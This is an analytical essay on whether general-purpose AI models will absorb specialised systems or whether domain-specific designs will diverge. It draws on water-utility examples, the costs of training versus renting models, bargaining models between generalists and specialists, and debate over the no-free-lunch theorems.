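# Will specialised AI systems diverge in design, or will general-purpose models absorb their tasks?

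## General-purpose and specialised systems, and the ways they can be alike

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems range from programs built for one job, such as locating leaks in a city's water pipes, to large language models that one company trains and millions of people use for unrelated tasks. For most of the field's history, nearly every working system was specialised. Since about 2018, general-purpose models have taken over a growing share of the work, first in language and then elsewhere, and how far this will go is an open question. Farm advice, river forecasting, grid control and companionship for older people could each keep their own technology, or they could all come to rely on the same few models, in which case a flaw in one model might affect all four at once.

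### Models, and the software around them

Most current AI uses neural networks, which consist of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training repeatedly runs examples, called training data, through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The network's architecture specifies how many units it has, how they are arranged in layers, and which calculations take place between them. The best-known architecture is the transformer, which computes how relevant each part of an input, such as a word in a sentence, is to the other parts.

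A model is the weights plus the architecture, and people rarely use one on its own. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents and found the boundary between model and system very unclear. They proposed that trained numbers belong to the model and everything else belongs to the system around it. By this test, a stored page of instructions and a database of documents are both outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Engineers use the term "scaffolding" for software that helps a model plan steps or use tools. It can be as simple as a calculator, the example given in the first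 *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

A general-purpose model is a single trained model meant for many unrelated tasks, but the category has no sharp boundary. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only to transcribe speech, play chess or predict weather is too narrow to count, even if its training took ten times as many operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader category that includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because biologists can adapt it to a variety of tasks. Those tasks all concern molecules, though, so it seems more natural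 to call AlphaFold 3 a broad specialised model.

A base model is the product of pre-training, a first, broad round of training. Developers train it further to make other models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. Some general-purpose models use a design called mixture-of-experts, which runs only part of the network on each input, but developers still release each of them as one model.

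A specialised system is one built or adapted for a single domain or task. The specialised part may be the weights, the architecture or the data, or only the software around a model that thousands of other firms also pay to use.

### Ways to specialise, from deepest to shallowest

A model trained from scratch for one task can be specialised in every part. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, Mini-Enedina, which was trained to solve one engineering problem: how a loaded shaft bends, bears stress and fatigues. It has 37.5 million weights, compared with billions or more in large language models, and it learned from 60,000 examples generated by a physics solver. On held-out problems of the same kind, its answers passed every automated check of their structure and numbers. When asked about history or literature, it produced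 repetitive nonsense. The team did not test a general model fine-tuned on the same examples, so nobody knows whether training from scratch gained anything over fine-tuning, which is cheaper.

The cost of training a model from scratch varies by a factor of more than a million. Training a leading general-purpose system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, now takes about three hours and $73 of rented computing, down from roughly $43,000 at the time. Computing for a narrow model may therefore cost very little, leaving good data as the main expense.

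Fine-tuning trains a base model further on a smaller set of examples from one domain, such as radiology scans. This changes the model's weights but not its architecture. A cheaper variant freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Leitão Filho and colleagues class fine-tuning as a weaker form of specialising, since the general training remains underneath. Computing is usually the smaller part of the cost, and *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) describes collecting a large, representative set of examples as often the hardest step. EU law treats most fine-tuning as a minor change. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, whoever modifies a model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

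Fine-tuning also depends on the base model's owner, who can withdraw the service or the model. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and according to its *Deprecations* page, remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download.

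Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student has its own weights and is often much smaller, which makes it cheaper to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, on the outputs of another, DeepSeek-R1, and mentions projects that needed as few as 1,000 teacher examples. The $10,000 excludes the cost of pre-training the student. A distilled model can look independent of its teacher even when its training data contain the teacher's mistakes.

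Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights. When a question arrives, software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. This requires maintaining the documents and processing longer inputs, but it can make fine-tuning redundant. *MedMeta* (2026) compared how well Google's general model Gemma and its medically fine-tuned counterpart, MedGemma, drew conclusions from sets of medical studies. Without the source material, MedGemma scored higher with AI graders. When both models were given the source material, neither the AI graders nor human experts found a significant difference.

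The shallowest way to specialise a general-purpose model is to give it instructions and tools. A developer writes a page describing the job and connects the model to a calculator, a map or a booking system. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) calls prompt-writing a lightweight form of adaptation because it doesn't change the model's weights. The developer can also reuse the same text with a newer model. The costs are staff time and a fee for each use.

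### Alike at one level, different at another

Two systems can match in architecture, weights, training data, surrounding software, supplier or behaviour, and a match in one of these does not guarantee a match in another. Amazon's forecasting model Chronos is a transformer, like most chatbots, but it learned from series of measurements and shares no weights with any chatbot. Two law firms may rent the same model from the same supplier and connect it to different archives. Separately trained models, which have different weights, may still give the same wrong answers.

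Systems can also be alike in their outcomes, which matters most to the people they affect. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) distinguishes shared data and models from what it calls outcome homogenisation, in which the same person gets the same bad result from one system after another. It found that sharing training data appears to make this worse. In this sense, a monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes.

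A water utility might have a leak detector, a demand forecast and a customer help line. For leaks, *Multiple Leak Localization in Water Distribution Networks through Graph Neural Networks* (Ajoodani, Nazif and Ramazi, 2026) uses a model that follows the layout of the pipes, with junctions as points and pipes as links, to locate several simultaneous leaks from a few pressure sensors. The test networks had only 31 and 92 points, so the method may not scale to larger ones. Other utilities detect leaks by sound, which requires a different kind of model. *San Jose Water Tauts Leak Detection Program*, in Trenchless Technology, reports 13,600 acoustic sensors on one Californian network.

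Water demand is a series of numbers over time. *Water Demand Forecasting of District Metered Areas through Learned Consumer Representations* (2025) describes how demand forecasting moved from statistical formulas to recurrent networks, which process a series step by step, and then to transformers. Its method learns consumption habits from smart meters, then uses them to forecast a district's hourly demand. A utility could instead try a time-series foundation model, which is pretrained on many kinds of measurements over time. *Leveraging Exogenous Signals for Hydrology Time Series Forecasting* (2025) names two, Chronos and Tsinghua University's Sundial. Such models can forecast a new series zero-shot, meaning without training on data from that task.

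The help line handles language, so a rented general-purpose model is the obvious choice for it. *GenAI models for urban water systems* (Latifi, Beig Zali and Savić, 2025) reviews the prospects for utilities. The mapping company Esri describes a Lithuanian example on its *Water Utilities* page, in which a language model interprets a message about an outage, then mapping software finds the affected buildings and compiles figures for the regulator.

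| Level | Leak detector | Demand forecast | Help line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Graph neural network | Recurrent network or transformer | Transformer |
| Weights | Trained for this pipe network | Trained for this district | Same as the supplier's other customers |
| Training data | Leak scenarios and pressures | Meter readings | Very large collections of text |
| Surrounding software | Sensor feeds, pipe model | Meter database, pump schedules | Documents, maps, chat window |
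| Supplier | Engineering firm or in-house team | Engineering firm or in-house team | AI company |
| Typical failure | Misses small leaks | Misjudges a change in habits | States something false with confidence |

The three systems in this table have little in common, but systems that do the same job at neighbouring utilities can be more alike. The two utilities' help lines may run on identical weights from one supplier, while their leak detectors share only a published architecture. Across a country's water sector, the systems within each utility could therefore vary widely in design, while the help lines, at least, hardly differ from one utility to another.

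One system can also mix designs. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a simulated copy of the pipes to test whether a leak, a surge in demand, a faulty sensor or a misplaced valve best explains the readings. Ordinary code computes every number. A language model audits the result and may add an objection, but it cannot overturn a failed check. In a replay of 194 repairs from a Chinese utility's register, with simulated pressure readings, the system recommended five excavations from pressure alone, three of them in the right district. Using the flow into each district, it identified the right district for 85 repairs. A version with language models in both the planning and auditing roles made the same decisions to act or abstain as the code did alone. A survey of utilities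 that "use language models" would count this system, even though the language models did not change any of these decisions.

### Three outcomes

Absorption means that general-purpose models do the domain tasks themselves. At the utility, the model behind the help line would also take in the pressure readings and identify the leaking pipe, with only instructions to set it up. A sign of absorption would be that utilities retire their purpose-built detectors without losing accuracy. Using a language model somewhere in the system is not enough, as Mu and colleagues' auditor shows.

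If AI systems diverge, each domain will have systems of its own design, which is close to Eric Drexler's picture of AI as many separate services. Systems for detecting leaks and for answering help lines would still differ in architecture, weights and data, and a better chatbot would not improve leak detection. Divergence would be more likely if purpose-built models kept their lead through several generations of general-purpose releases, since a lead over one generation is weak evidence.

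In the middle outcome, specialised systems share a few base models, with a domain layer of specialised training, data and tools added to them. *DBES* (2026) describes a "general-then-specialized" pathway as already frequent in applications. Evidence for this outcome would be both that removing the domain layer makes a system clearly worse at its task and that retiring a base model disables products in several industries at once. This outcome differs from absorption only in degree, since even a page of instructions is a thin layer. A reasonable place to draw the line is where good performance starts to depend on domain training, private data or a domain tool. The three systems at one utility could have different outcomes.

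### From expert systems to general pretrained models

Early AI consisted largely of rules that people wrote by hand. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s encoded a specialist's knowledge as if-then statements, with one system per specialty. Machine learning systems learned from examples instead, and they became dominant after 2012, when the AlexNet network showed what deep neural networks could do with images. Developers still built a separate model for each task. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes how businesses used separate models to predict which customers would leave, assess credit risk and detect fraud, with developers working closely with each department to choose the inputs by hand.

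Google's 2018 language model BERT helped shift developers towards pretraining a model once on general text and then fine-tuning a copy for each task. With GPT-3, in 2020, users could often put a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes a history in which different tasks came to share more of their design. Machine learning let them share learning algorithms, deep learning let them share architectures, and foundation models (the paper's term for broadly trained, adaptable models) let them share the model itself. In *Foundation models in brief*, Schneider (2022) raised the prospect that a few very large models, controlled by a few corporations, might replace many task-specific ones.

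Finance provided an early test. BloombergGPT, trained mainly on Bloomberg's own financial documents, beat GPT-3 on financial tasks, but Hasan and colleagues recount that the general-purpose GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT. GPT-4 also had far more computing power behind it, so we can't tell from these results whether its breadth or its scale gave it the advantage, though people often cite them as a win for generality.

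### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show when one expensive shared model is cheaper than many small ones, and who gains from the arrangement, but it must take the models' abilities as given. Learning theory addresses those abilities by giving conditions under which training on one task improves performance on another (positive transfer) or worsens it (negative transfer), though these conditions are often hard to check on real data. The theory of modular systems addresses whether separate parts are easier to build, test and repair, even where a single model could do everything.

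Head-to-head tests, which give general-purpose and specialised systems the same task, are the most direct evidence, but they go out of date quickly because each new model can change the result. Test scores also do not reliably predict usefulness in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. Measuring how alike models are can reveal shared errors that a list of suppliers would miss, but it cannot show which design is better. Deployment records show what farms, utilities and companies use. Those choices reflect price, habit and regulation as well as merit, and the records often omit the underlying model.

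## Economic theory: shared training costs, running costs and bargaining

An organisation that uses AI pays to build a model, directly or through its supplier's prices, and pays again each time the model runs. A general-purpose model costs less to build per user because many users share the cost. Specialised models are often cheaper to run because they are smaller and need less computing for each answer. Which saving is larger depends on the domain, and both costs are changing quickly.

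### Economies of scale and scope

A product has economies of scale when its average cost falls as output rises. If a model costs F to train and c to produce each answer, the average cost of its first q answers is F/q + c. Training that costs $100 million therefore adds $1 to the cost of each answer if the model gives 100 million answers, but only a tenth of a cent if it gives 100 billion.

Economies of scope exist when one producer can make two products more cheaply than two separate producers could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, identified economies of both scale and scope in general-purpose AI. They divided the costs into a large fixed cost for pre-training, a much smaller fixed cost for each fine-tuned version, and a low cost of running the model. Since one language model can, with minor changes, plan a holiday or look for errors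 in code, its owner can spread the pre-training cost across industries as well as users.

An exaggerated example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose building a separate AI system for each task in the economy costs $1 trillion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way. Ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate systems and $1.009 trillion with the general model. A hundred tasks cost $100 trillion with separate systems and $1.099 trillion with the general model.

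The shared model also changes when tasks become worth automating. With separate systems, automation would spread slowly from the most valuable tasks downwards, and nobody would spend $1 trillion to automate a task worth $5 billion. Once somebody has paid for the general model, that task becomes worth automating immediately, along with every other task worth more than $1 billion.

The result depends heavily on how much of the cost is shared. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, a hundred tasks would cost $50.5 trillion, so sharing would save only about half. The example also assumes that a system for one task costs as much to build as a system for all of them. That may be roughly right for legal advice, which draws on broad knowledge of language and the world, but it is clearly wrong for a model as narrow as Mini-Enedina, the shaft-analysis model.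 If a developer can train an adequate model for a few thousand dollars, sharing the cost would save little.

Vipra and Korinek expected these economies to produce a concentrated market for the most capable models. Training GPT-4 cost over $100 million by the estimate they used, and a new entrant would also need scarce chips, data and engineers. Companies that train large models for the same tasks duplicate one another's spending, so in principle a single producer would be cheapest, which economists call a natural monopoly. But a single producer can raise its prices. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

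Fourteen months later the frontier was competitive too. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. People comparing answers preferred the first-ranked laboratory's model to the fourth-ranked laboratory's only about 58% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so high fixed costs had evidently not kept out entrants with enough money. Korinek and Vipra no longer described the market as concentrated, though they still thought rising training costs might concentrate it later.

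A monopoly supplier of general-purpose models could charge far more than its running costs, which would give customers a reason to build specialised models of their own. Competition between suppliers keeps rented models cheap, so it may help general-purpose models absorb specialised tasks, even though it also gives users several base models to choose from.

### When a specialised model pays for itself

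Specialised models can compete with cheaply rented general-purpose models if they cost even less to run. A service that sorts customer complaints doesn't need a model that can also draft contracts and write software, and if it uses one, it pays for the computing behind those unused abilities with every query. A developer can avoid this expense by distilling the needed ability into a smaller model.

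Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a specialised model costs $200,000 to build and $0.001 per query to run, while a general model costs $0.01 per query and nothing to set up. The specialised model saves $0.009 on each query, so it pays for itself after about 22 million queries ($200,000 / $0.009).

A general model also costs money to set up. Hasan and colleagues describe a Morgan Stanley tool that summarises client meetings in seconds but relies on regulatory data pipelines, model-risk controls and an oversight group. If $150,000 of the $200,000 went on work that either model would need, the specialised model's extra set-up cost would be only $50,000, which it would recover after about 5.6 million queries.

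In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost of a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. A fall of that size in the invented prices would give very different results depending on which costs it affected.

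| What changes | Cost to build | Specialised, per query | General, per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 | $0.001 | $0.01 | 22 million |
| General price falls 13-fold | $200,000 | $0.001 | $0.00077 | Never |
| Both running prices fall 13-fold | $200,000 | $0.000077 | $0.00077 | 289 million |
| Building cost and both running prices fall 13-fold | $15,400 | $0.000077 | $0.00077 | 22 million |

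The second row describes a buyer who builds a specialised model once and never updates it. If the general model's price fell smoothly at this rate, it would match the specialised model's $0.001 in about 11 months. Only a buyer with more than about 77 million queries a year, or 210,000 a day, would recover the $200,000 before then.

The third row describes a specialist whose running costs fall as fast as the general model's. Its model is still ten times cheaper to run, but the saving on each query is a thirteenth of what it was, so it takes 13 times as many queries to recover the building cost. But cheaper queries may encourage people to make more of them. If use also grew 13-fold, the specialist would break even on the same date as before.

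Some evidence supports the assumption that both prices fall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A specialist can therefore rebuild on a better small model from time to time, though each rebuild costs money. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because newer frontier models are also cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

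The 13-fold figure is an average and could mislead if applied to a particular domain. Roodman and Bye found falls of 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They also found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Tasks that general models have handled adequately for years may therefore be getting cheaper more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what language models cost to run, cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. If only the general model's price fell, and by 3.23-fold, the specialised model in the example would still pay for itself after about 95 million queries.

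None of these benchmarks covers crop advice or river flow, and a price per test question excludes the cost of having people check the answers. Some of the fall in price may also be temporary. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the decline may reflect a subsidy to users.

A single price per query is also a simplification. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) analyses the menus that providers offer, including plans with minimum or maximum spending. Heavy users have the most to gain from a specialised model, so a supplier of general models has a reason to offer them better terms than it offers other customers.

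### Bargaining over a shared model

Specialist firms with valuable data can negotiate, although the break-even calculation assumes that they either accept a price or build alone. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a healthcare provider that could use its existing treatment records to fine-tune GPT-4, whereas OpenAI would have to buy such data to offer healthcare itself. They therefore doubt that AI companies could entirely replace the firms that build on their models.

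Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model the negotiation as a game between a generalist, which builds the base model, and a domain specialist, which adapts it. The two first agree on the generalist's share of revenue, δ. The generalist then raises the model's performance to α₀, and the specialist raises it further, to α₁. Revenue depends on the final performance. In the paper's illustration, the generalist has an 80% share and raises performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. Revenue is then 25, of which the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, before costs.

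The solution works backwards from the last step. Suppose that revenue equals α₁, and that each side's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so that the generalist pays c₀α₀² and the specialist pays c₁(α₁ − α₀)². The specialist goes on improving the model until one more unit of performance would cost as much as the 1 − δ it earns, which gives an improvement of (1 − δ)/(2c₁). By the same reasoning, the generalist stops at α₀ = δ/(2c₀). The final performance is the sum of the two:

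α₁ = δ/(2c₀) + (1 − δ)/(2c₁)

Each side invests more when it gets a larger share of the revenue, so a firm with the power to take all the revenue can do better by sharing it. If the specialist can improve the model at half the generalist's cost (c₁ = c₀/2), a generalist that could set the split would still leave the specialist a third of the revenue. With the same costs, a specialist that could set the split would leave the generalist nothing and do all the work itself, which is close to building a model from scratch.

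This version of the game assumes that every extra unit of performance earns the same revenue. The specialist's improvement therefore does not depend on how good the base model already is, and a better base model would not displace any of the specialist's work. That assumption is unlikely to hold everywhere. For instance, customers may pay little to improve transcription that is already nearly perfect, so a new base model could leave a specialist in that market with nothing worth adding. Whether general-purpose models absorb specialists' tasks therefore depends partly on how much customers in each domain will pay for the last few points of accuracy.

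Laufer and colleagues then extend the game to many specialists. They find that if a specialist's profit has a single peak as its investment rises, the answers to two questions about the base model before any adaptation largely determine what that specialist does.

| Would its share of revenue cover its costs with the model as it is? | Would a small improvement earn it more than it costs? | What the specialist does |
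|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributes: improves the model, then sells it |
| Yes | No | Free-rides: sells the model unimproved |
| No | Yes | Contributes if some larger investment would be profitable, otherwise abstains |
| No | No | Abstains: makes no deal |

When specialists contribute, they produce the shared-base outcome, in which a specialised system is built on a general model. The legal assistant CoCounsel appears to be an example. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) report in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that lawyers, other experts and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions for its fine-tuning. When specialists free-ride, the outcome is close to absorption, because they add little to the general model. When they abstain, the domain keeps its older technology or has none.

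The game offers little evidence about divergence, because Laufer and colleagues normally assume that a specialist earns nothing without a deal. A firm that could profitably build its own model would earn something without a deal, and could therefore demand better terms. The game also simplifies contracts by having the parties share revenue, whereas Qian and colleagues describe providers that charge one fee for fine-tuning and another for use, both usually based on the volume of data.

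In Qian and colleagues' model, two competing specialists rent from the same provider. As computing gets cheaper, consumers and the provider gain, but the specialists' profits may fall. Earlier research on information technology suggests this could happen because lower costs can intensify competition over quality. If so, cheap fine-tuning could lead to more specialised training without making specialised firms more profitable.

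Specialists may also find it hard to leave their first supplier. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, consider a specialist that learns one model's strengths and failures through use, which makes further adaptation of that model cheaper. When this effect is strong enough, the model's developer gains by charging a low fee at first, so that the specialist builds up experience and stays when a rival arrives. The specialist can switch more easily if its experience also applies to other models.

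Many specialised products could thus depend on a few base models for a long time. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's open Qwen models. The count shows how many adaptations one family of base models can support, but not how many are in use.

### AI agents as builders of specialised models

AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, could weaken the case for sharing by making specialised models cheaper to build. If an agent can prepare the data, choose a base model, run the training and test the result, the $200,000 in the example might fall to a few thousand dollars. Similarly, Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that automating machine-learning engineering would probably reduce the need for scarce talent behind the frontier.

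The cost of the coding part has dropped. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyses results from WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which models write code and revise it after feedback. GPT-4 from June 2023 cost about 60 cents to reach a score that the open model Llama 3.3 70B later matched for about a seventh of a cent. If costs halve every two months, they fall 64-fold each year, much faster than Roodman and Bye's average.

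However, a benchmark comes with a task and feedback, while a company that wants a specialised model must usually produce both itself. CoCounsel's 30,000 questions took six months because people had to decide what a good legal answer looks like. Agents may help with that work too, but they cannot give a developer the right to use private records, and a hospital or utility may still want its own staff to test the result.

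Suppose engineering makes up $120,000 of the $200,000 building cost, and data and expert time make up the other $80,000. If agents cut only the engineering cost 13-fold, the total falls to about $89,000. At the original running prices, the specialised model then pays for itself after about 10 million queries instead of 22 million. If both running prices have also fallen 13-fold, it needs about 129 million queries. In this example, cheaper general models hinder specialisation more than agents help it. The break-even point would return to 22 million only if the whole building cost fell as fast as the running prices.

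The two trends are also linked because the agents are general-purpose models, so progress that makes them better engineers may also make them better at the domain task. A leak detector built by an agent would still have its own weights and perhaps its own architecture, so it would count as divergence. But the utility might depend on the agent to update and repair it, and utilities that used the same agent could end up with similar detectors.

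A generalist does not always beat specialists, even when specialising means only writing instructions and choosing tools. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents bid in auctions to work on financial research questions. The researchers added a generalist with all four available tools, which covered tasks such as searching company filings and extracting text from web pages, but specialised agents still won auctions frequently. The researchers suggest that the generalist's instructions were broad and cautious because they had to fit advice on every part of the job into a limited prompt. A larger prompt might narrow the gap. The result is about instructions and tools, so it supports building specialised software around models more than training separate models.

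### Small markets

Small markets make both absorption and specialisation difficult. If 50,000 growers of a minor crop each asked an advice service ten questions a year, or 500,000 queries in total, the specialised model in the original example would take 44 years to pay for itself. If agents cut the building cost to $15,400 and running prices stayed the same, that would fall to about three and a half years, but if running prices also fell 13-fold, it would return to 44 years.

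Eldercare is a large industry, but it divides into smaller markets by language, national rules and medical condition. A companion service with 2,000 users who each make 20 queries a day would take about a year and a half to reach 22 million queries. In the example, the general model's price falls 13-fold a year, so it would drop below the specialised model's running cost well before then.

These figures seem to favour absorption, since a general model is already available and each extra query costs very little. But its developer has little reason to collect data on a minor crop, or to check how the model responds when a confused person describes a fall, because the extra revenue would be tiny. In the terms of Laufer and colleagues' game, a local firm might free-ride by selling the model as it is, or abstain if field trials, safety checks and liability insurance cost more than its share of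 the revenue. If it abstains, growers could have only a general model that nobody has tested on their crop.

One solution is to pool several small markets. A single model for many minor crops would spread the building cost over more growers, provided the crops are similar enough for data on one to help with the others.

Governments could also contribute money, and they already subsidise AI computing. Beijing, for example, has committed 100 million yuan a year to firms that offer services based on large models. But Qian and colleagues find that computing subsidies benefit consumers only when computing and data preparation are relatively cheap. In Xu and colleagues' model, a subsidy for using a base model can lead its developer to raise the fee by more than the subsidy. For a minor crop with few good records, data preparation is likely to be the main expense, so subsidising the data directly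 may help more than subsidising computing.

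## Learning theory: does training on everything help or hurt a single task?

Like a pooled model for minor crops, a general-purpose model relies on data from one domain to improve predictions in another. It does so on a far larger scale, because its developers train it on a large part of everything people have written. Learning theory has some results on when this works. The most famous of them, the "no free lunch" theorem, is much too weak to show that specialists must win, though people often cite it as proof.

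### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the theorem for search, meaning the hunt for the best item in a finite set. A problem f assigns one of finitely many costs to every item. A search algorithm a picks items one at a time, without repeats, and learns the cost of each. Let d be a sequence of costs that it might see in its first m picks. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

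Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible problem f. Any measure of success that depends only on the costs seen therefore has the same average for both algorithms. If an algorithm beats random search on some problems, it must lose to random search on the rest by the same total amount.

In a related theorem about learning from labelled examples, every learner gets an average of 50% of unseen examples right across all possible ways of assigning yes/no labels. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit the theorem to separate work by Schaffer in 1994 and Wolpert in 1996. For example, two unseen inputs, A and B, have four possible labellings. The theorem gives all four equal weight, so any pair of predictions averages one correct out of two.

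| True labels of A and B | Number right if the prediction is "yes, yes" | Number right if the prediction is "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| No, yes | 1 | 0 |
| No, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two possible predictions also average one correct label. Seeing other examples doesn't improve that average. Even if a learner has seen a hundred other inputs, all labelled "yes", the four labellings of A and B remain equally likely, because the theorem counts each combination of labels once.

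In real problems, past data carry information about new data. A river's flow today, for example, is usually close to its flow yesterday. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values within any problem produces another problem in the set. Shuffling the days in a river's record would produce wild jumps that no river makes. They conclude that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to meet this condition.

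Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool and not a description of the world. How well an algorithm does depends on how closely it fits the problems it is used on. But he adds that the fact that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm. Its supporters still have to explain which problems are common and why the algorithm suits them.

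Goldblum and colleagues try to do this for neural networks. They measure the simplicity of data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more is below one in a million. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks appear to favour simple patterns even outside the domain they were designed for. In one experiment, the team converted tables of data into images, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned enough for the team to prove meaningful limits on their errors on new data.

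Wolpert would presumably reply, as he did to an earlier argument of this kind, that a preference for simplicity is one more assumption about which problems occur. That seems right, but a lot of evidence supports the assumption.

The evidence supports using one architecture in many domains, but it doesn't establish that general-purpose models will absorb specialised tasks, because models with the same architecture can have entirely different weights. The no free lunch theorems can't answer that question either, because they compare learning algorithms, and a single general algorithm can produce thousands of specialised models.

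### The case that specialists will win

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make the most direct theoretical case against absorption. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long worked at Meta. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. An algorithm performs well only by fitting its target problems, which is their reading of no free lunch.
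2. Every system has finite capacity and energy. If it spreads them over more and more tasks, the share for each task approaches zero.
3. Tasks that share a model can interfere with one another, because they compete for the same weights or push them in opposite directions.
4. Users abandon systems that cost too much or make too many errors in the domain they care about, much as natural selection removes badly adapted organisms.
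5. Specialised systems have in fact produced dramatic advances. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, had training and an architecture designed for its task.

They conclude that an AI system asked to fold both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to match a protein specialist at folding proteins.

The first premise is sound, but the second, about finite capacity, doesn't follow from it, although Goldfeder and colleagues present the two as the same point. Wolpert and Macready's theorem doesn't consider computing time and would hold even for a machine with unlimited energy. The finite-capacity premise therefore needs its own argument, and it is convincing mainly when the two systems are the same size. General-purpose models are usually far larger than their specialised rivals. If a generalist had 1,000 times a specialist's capacity and divided it evenly among 100 tasks, each task would still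 get ten times what the specialist has. Tasks can also share capacity, since the same ability to read a table can serve both medicine and accounting.

AlphaFold shows how much a focused effort can achieve, but the older methods it surpassed were also built for proteins, so its success is little evidence of how a generalist with the same data and computing would have done. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a generalist might keep up if it develops specialised parts internally, as in mixture-of-experts models. Such a model would still be one general-purpose product to a water utility, so its success would count as absorption.

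Their proposal is closer to a shared base than the title suggests. They want researchers to judge AI by how quickly it learns new skills. They recommend that systems first acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data, which could let a company build many specialists from one starting point. However, they also reject the idea that any single architecture should dominate.

The paper continues a public argument from December 2025. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play terribly compared with computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that brains and AI foundation models are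 approximately Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. On chess, he found it remarkable that people had invented the game at all. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither general nor universal in these senses. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

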